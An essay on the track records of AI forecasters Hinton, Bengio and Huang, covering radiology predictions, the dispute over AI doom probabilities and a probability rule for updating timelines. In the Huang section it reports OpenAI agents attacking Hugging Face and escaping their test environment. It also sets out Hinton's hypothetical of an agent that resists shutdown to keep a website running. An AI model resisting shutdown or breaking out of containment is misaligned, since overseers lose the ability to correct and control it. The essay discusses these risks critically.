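Hinton made the prediction at a machine learning conference in Toronto. In the version Inside Story quotes, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected.

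Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the prediction held up much better. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds the performance of human radiologists. Smithsonian Magazine reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Some draft reports, and others alert doctors to urgent scans. So Hinton's five-year estimate was too short, but his ten-year estimate was roughly right if he meant only reading images.

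The advice was bad. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* attribute the growth to an ageing population and more use of scans in diagnosis.

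How many radiologists hospitals need depends on the number of scans divided by the number each radiologist can read. Suppose 1,000 radiologists read 20 million scans a year, or 20,000 each, and AI lets each of them read 30,000. If the number of scans stays the same, 667 radiologists can do the work. If it rises to 30 million, hospitals still need all 1,000. Hinton's advice took account of how many scans each radiologist could read, but not of growth in the number of scans. He also assumed that reading scans was the whole job, but radiologists carry out procedures and advise other doctors too.

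Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so halting training in 2016 would have reduced the supply from about 2021. If a career lasts 30 years, five missing years of trainees would eventually shrink the profession by about a sixth. Nobody ordered a halt, but Hinton's prediction did some harm. A young radiologist writing in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton made it, calls his words "consequential" and says they helped put people off the specialty, which later had a shortage.

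Hinton admitted the mistake to the New York Times in May 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope, he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His 2018 comments to Ford about medical images give this some support. But in 2016 he had told people to stop training radiologists, and the number of radiology jobs then rose, so he was also wrong about the direction of employment. He now expects a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to read most scans.

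### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

Huang gave several interviews in September 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was still in the news. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called it irresponsible and unscientific to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years. Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected that those who warn of one have "ulterior reasons".

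On 23 September the New York Times published a podcast in which Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's risk estimate of 10 to 20%. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his example was Hinton's advice about radiologists.

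Hinton answered three weeks later in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. In the passage Constantin quotes, he said that if you heard there was a 10% chance of a bus crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

Huang is right that the estimate doesn't come from a calculation, and Hinton had said so himself. In August he told CNN that such figures were a "wild guess". On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, he said that 10% didn't seem crazy to him but that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knew how to estimate it.

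The event being forecast is also unclear. In April 2025, Hinton told CBS there was the same 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control. Klein asked about the collapse of society, and Constantin describes the figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. AI could take control without killing everyone, and society could collapse without AI being in control, so a careful forecaster would give each event its own probability.

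The bus example doesn't answer Huang's objection, because it assumes the number he was disputing. A bus company could establish a 10% crash risk by counting its journeys and crashes, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

Hinton's reply works better as an argument that the exact number doesn't matter. Someone who commuted on a bus with a 1% chance of crashing on each trip could expect five crashes a year, over about 500 trips. Hardly anyone would get on that bus either, so the argument for caution still holds if Hinton's estimate is ten times too high. But a passenger who refuses to board can usually take another bus, while slowing AI down might delay new medicines and many other benefits. How small a risk is worth avoiding depends on what people would lose by avoiding it, which the example leaves out.

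Huang said little about why Hinton thinks there is a danger. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton's main reason is that an AI system may derive subgoals its makers never intended. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running. The agent can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody asked it to and it has no wish to survive for its own sake. Hinton worries that the same kind of reasoning could lead a very capable system to conclude that people are in the way.

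Huang came closest to addressing this when he described alignment as telling software which methods it may not use to reach its objective. That works for methods the developers have thought of, but OpenAI's agents still got out of their test environment.

Huang's 0% is also a prediction, and a much bolder one than Hinton's. The logarithmic penalty used to train language models can also score human forecasts. If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 15% gets a penalty of −ln(0.85), or 0.16, and a forecast of 0% gets none. If there is a catastrophe, the 15% forecast gets a penalty of −ln(0.15), or 1.9, and the 0% forecast gets an infinite one. Huang could justify 0% only with evidence that completely rules out a catastrophe, and he offered none.

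Huang was also wrong about Hinton's record, because developers soon added the reasoning that chatbots lacked in 2023, as Hinton had expected. In the Guardian, Hinton gave a different example, saying that people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents that learn to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". This shows that some of his critics were wrong, but the prediction would count for more if he had given it a date or a probability beforehand.

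Huang's warning that frightening forecasts could put young people off going to college deserves more attention than it got, and the shortage of radiologists is a fair example of the harm he had in mind. The two men agree more than they seem to about what companies should do. According to Dina, Huang backed outside safety auditors and said that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

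### Building a technology and forecasting it

People often defer to Hinton and Bengio about the future of AI because they helped to invent it. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, explains why this didn't work for predictions about radiology in 2016. He says the people making them, who knew how to write programs that could tell a dog from a sailboat, "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

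Other inventors have done no better. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He was too optimistic about his own field, while Rutherford was too pessimistic about his when he made the "moonshine" remark.

People learn to forecast by seeing how their forecasts turn out, which weather forecasters do every day. Someone who makes predictions 20 years ahead will see only two or three results in a working life, so 50 years in the field gave Hinton almost no practice at long-range forecasting. He had plenty of practice at judging whether a network could learn a particular task, and his record is best there. Researchers at AI companies, including Hinton until 2023, also see some results before the public does.

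Mongan's criticism therefore applies more to the radiology prediction than to the timelines of 2023. The number of radiologists depends on hospitals, patients and the law, about which Hinton knew little. Bengio's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. But its date also depended on how much companies would spend and how many chips they could get, and his expertise in neural networks didn't help him much in predicting either. Even on the technical side he was only half right, because he backed the wrong change in training.

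### Errors in opposite directions

One objection is that if Hinton and Bengio were wrong by decades when they thought human-level AI was far away, they could be just as wrong now that they think it's close. This is reasonable, but it usually assumes the old forecasts were wrong, which nobody knows yet because human-level AI has not arrived. Hinton's 2015 forecast of "no sooner than 2070" might still turn out to be correct. But it conflicts with his newer forecast of 2028 to 2043, so at least one of the two is off by more than a decade.

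Some of their expectations on smaller questions can be checked. Machines learned to converse sooner than either Hinton or Bengio had expected. The effect on radiology jobs came later than Hinton expected, or has not come at all.

Correcting for the pioneers' past errors would mean moving their dates for new abilities earlier and their dates for social upheaval later, but there are too few cases to rely on for that. The cases do show that Hinton doesn't consistently exaggerate, as Huang implied he does, and that a critic can't just add 20 years to every date he gives.

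Hinton's estimate moved by about 27 years in 2023, yet both he and Bengio then gave new ranges only 15 years wide. A range should be narrower when the event seems closer, but people who have just changed their estimates that much have good reason to leave room for another large error. Hinton did so when he refused to rule out 100 years. Bengio left only a 10% chance for everything outside his range, including arrival in 2044, 2070 or the next century.

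### Two judgments from the same models

Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Two experts who agree are more convincing than one, but the difference is smaller if both could have made the same mistake.

Suppose a reader gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a leading researcher is three times as likely to have a change of mind like Hinton's in a world where it arrives by then as in a world where it doesn't. Hearing about one such researcher triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If a second researcher reaches the same view for entirely separate reasons, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second researcher is only reacting to the same evidence in the same way, the reader should stay at 43%.

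Hinton and Bengio are somewhere in between. Both could have been impressed by the same chatbots without talking to each other. If fluent language makes people overrate a machine, as Marcus argues, it would have misled both of them. They had also worked in the same small field for decades, and TIME describes Hinton as Bengio's mentor.

Hinton and Bengio gave up different beliefs, and Hinton's work on analogue hardware did not depend on ChatGPT. Someone who doubts Hinton's comparison of brains with computers can still accept what Bengio says about reasoning, and vice versa.

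Hinton and Bengio gave the same range, but their agreement adds almost no support for it. Hinton's forecast of five to 20 years appeared in the Guardian in early May, and Bengio's followed in June, in a document that also drew on Hinton's argument about digital hardware. Bengio may have arrived at the range himself, but he could easily have read Hinton's first.

Anyone who has used the models also risks counting the same evidence twice. A reader who was astonished by GPT-4 has already taken its abilities into account, and shouldn't do so again on learning that Hinton was astonished too. The pioneers can add knowledge that the reader lacks, such as which abilities they had expected to be hard and why.

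### What the admission cost them

People usually gain nothing by announcing that they were wrong, and Hinton and Bengio were admitting something worse, that their life's work might be dangerous. Bengio told TIME it was as if he had thought he was acting well all his life and then learned he had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". It took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Huang's talk of "ulterior reasons" is hard to reconcile with these admissions or with the two men's career choices. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Bengio had never left the university for higher pay in industry.

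Hinton and Bengio gave up less than it may seem, though. Hinton was 75 and had other reasons to retire. Both men became far more famous, and governments later put more than $200 million into Bengio's LawZero. Neither could have counted on the fame or the funding in the spring of 2023, so they were very probably sincere.

Sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate. Hinton was presumably just as sincere in his mistaken prediction about radiologists, and he had nothing to gain from it. Likewise, Huang would lose money if governments slowed AI down, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, but that doesn't show he is wrong about the risk.

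A difficult change of mind can also be hard to reverse. Someone who has publicly warned that his field may end in disaster would be embarrassed to say three years later that he had overreacted. So the fact that Hinton and Bengio have kept to their short timelines since 2023 is weaker evidence than their decision to adopt them.

### The rule on expected belief

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who expect AI to improve a great deal, and expect to be much more worried when it does, but are not very worried yet. He argues that if they already know the evidence will make them more worried, they should be more worried now.

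The reasoning comes from a basic rule of probability. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If A is the arrival of human-level AI by some year and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

Suppose someone gives A a 10% chance, would go up to 50% on seeing a model as good as GPT-4, and thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing one. The first term is 0.2 × 50%, which is already 10%. Nothing is left for the second term, so

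0.8 × P(A given not E) = 0,

and the person must fall to 0% if no such model appears. That would make sense only if they were certain that human-level AI could not arrive by that year without a GPT-4 along the way, by the time they were watching for one. Most people wouldn't be so sure. If they would still give it 5%, their belief today should be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%.

The rule's second term can't be negative, so P(E) can be at most P(A) divided by P(A given E). Someone who thinks A is 10% likely can give at most a 20% chance to evidence that would raise that to 50%. If they think the evidence is 60% likely, their probability for A should already be at least 30%.

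Under this rule, people can expect to change their minds without knowing in which direction, but they can't expect to end up more convinced on average. Surprising evidence doesn't break the rule. If a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row, someone who thought it was probably fair can become very suspicious, even though they were right not to be suspicious before.

### What the rule implies about the old estimates

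The figures in the example fit Hinton quite well. He told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, which leaves perhaps a 10% chance of it arriving sooner. He said he now thought it might be 20 years or less, which suggests a chance of at least 50%. So before 2023 he should have put the chance of ever being persuaded like this at no more than one in five.

Hinton's estimate in 2018 was consistent with his other beliefs. He thought machines were very unlikely to hold a good conversation in the 2020s, so a model like GPT-4 would have surprised him. By mid-2022 it should have surprised him much less. OpenAI had released GPT-3 two years earlier, researchers had published scaling laws, and Google had announced that PaLM could explain jokes. A better model within a year or so was more likely than not. If seeing one was going to change his mind, his estimate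 should have started to rise well before it did.

Hinton has a partial excuse. The rule assumes that people have already worked out what follows from the things they know, and nobody has. He couldn't have allowed in advance for his argument about identical copies, because it hadn't yet occurred to him. But this means his old estimate rested on an incomplete analysis, not that the world changed in 2023.

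Bengio's revision is harder to justify. He recalled expecting superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, and his new range was 5 to 20. If both were 90% intervals, his probability that it would arrive within 20 years rose from about 5% to about 95%. His odds went from 1:19 to 19:1, so the evidence would have to be 361 times as likely if superhuman AI was less than 20 years away as if it was further off. GPT-4 can't have been such strong evidence, because it could easily have existed by 2023 even if superhuman AI takes 30 years.

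Either his old estimate was too low or his new one was too high, and the rule can't be used to tell which. His account suggests the old one was the main error, because he said he had avoided thinking about the subject. The range of 20 to 100 years may also never have been a considered forecast. But a 95% chance within 20 years is a lot to conclude from one winter's experience with chatbots, and some of the jump was probably overreaction.

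Hofstadter gave no probabilities, so the rule can't be applied to him numerically. Still, his confidence weakened gradually, first after he heard EMI's music and again after he met Google's engineers in 2014, which is closer to how a belief should change when evidence arrives a little at a time.

Readers who are unsure what to make of the pioneers can apply the same rule to themselves. A reader might decide to take short timelines seriously, and give human-level AI an 80% chance by 2040, only once AI finishes a months-long research project without help. If they see a 60% chance of that happening by mid-2028, they should already give human-level AI by 2040 at least a 48% chance (60% of 80%).
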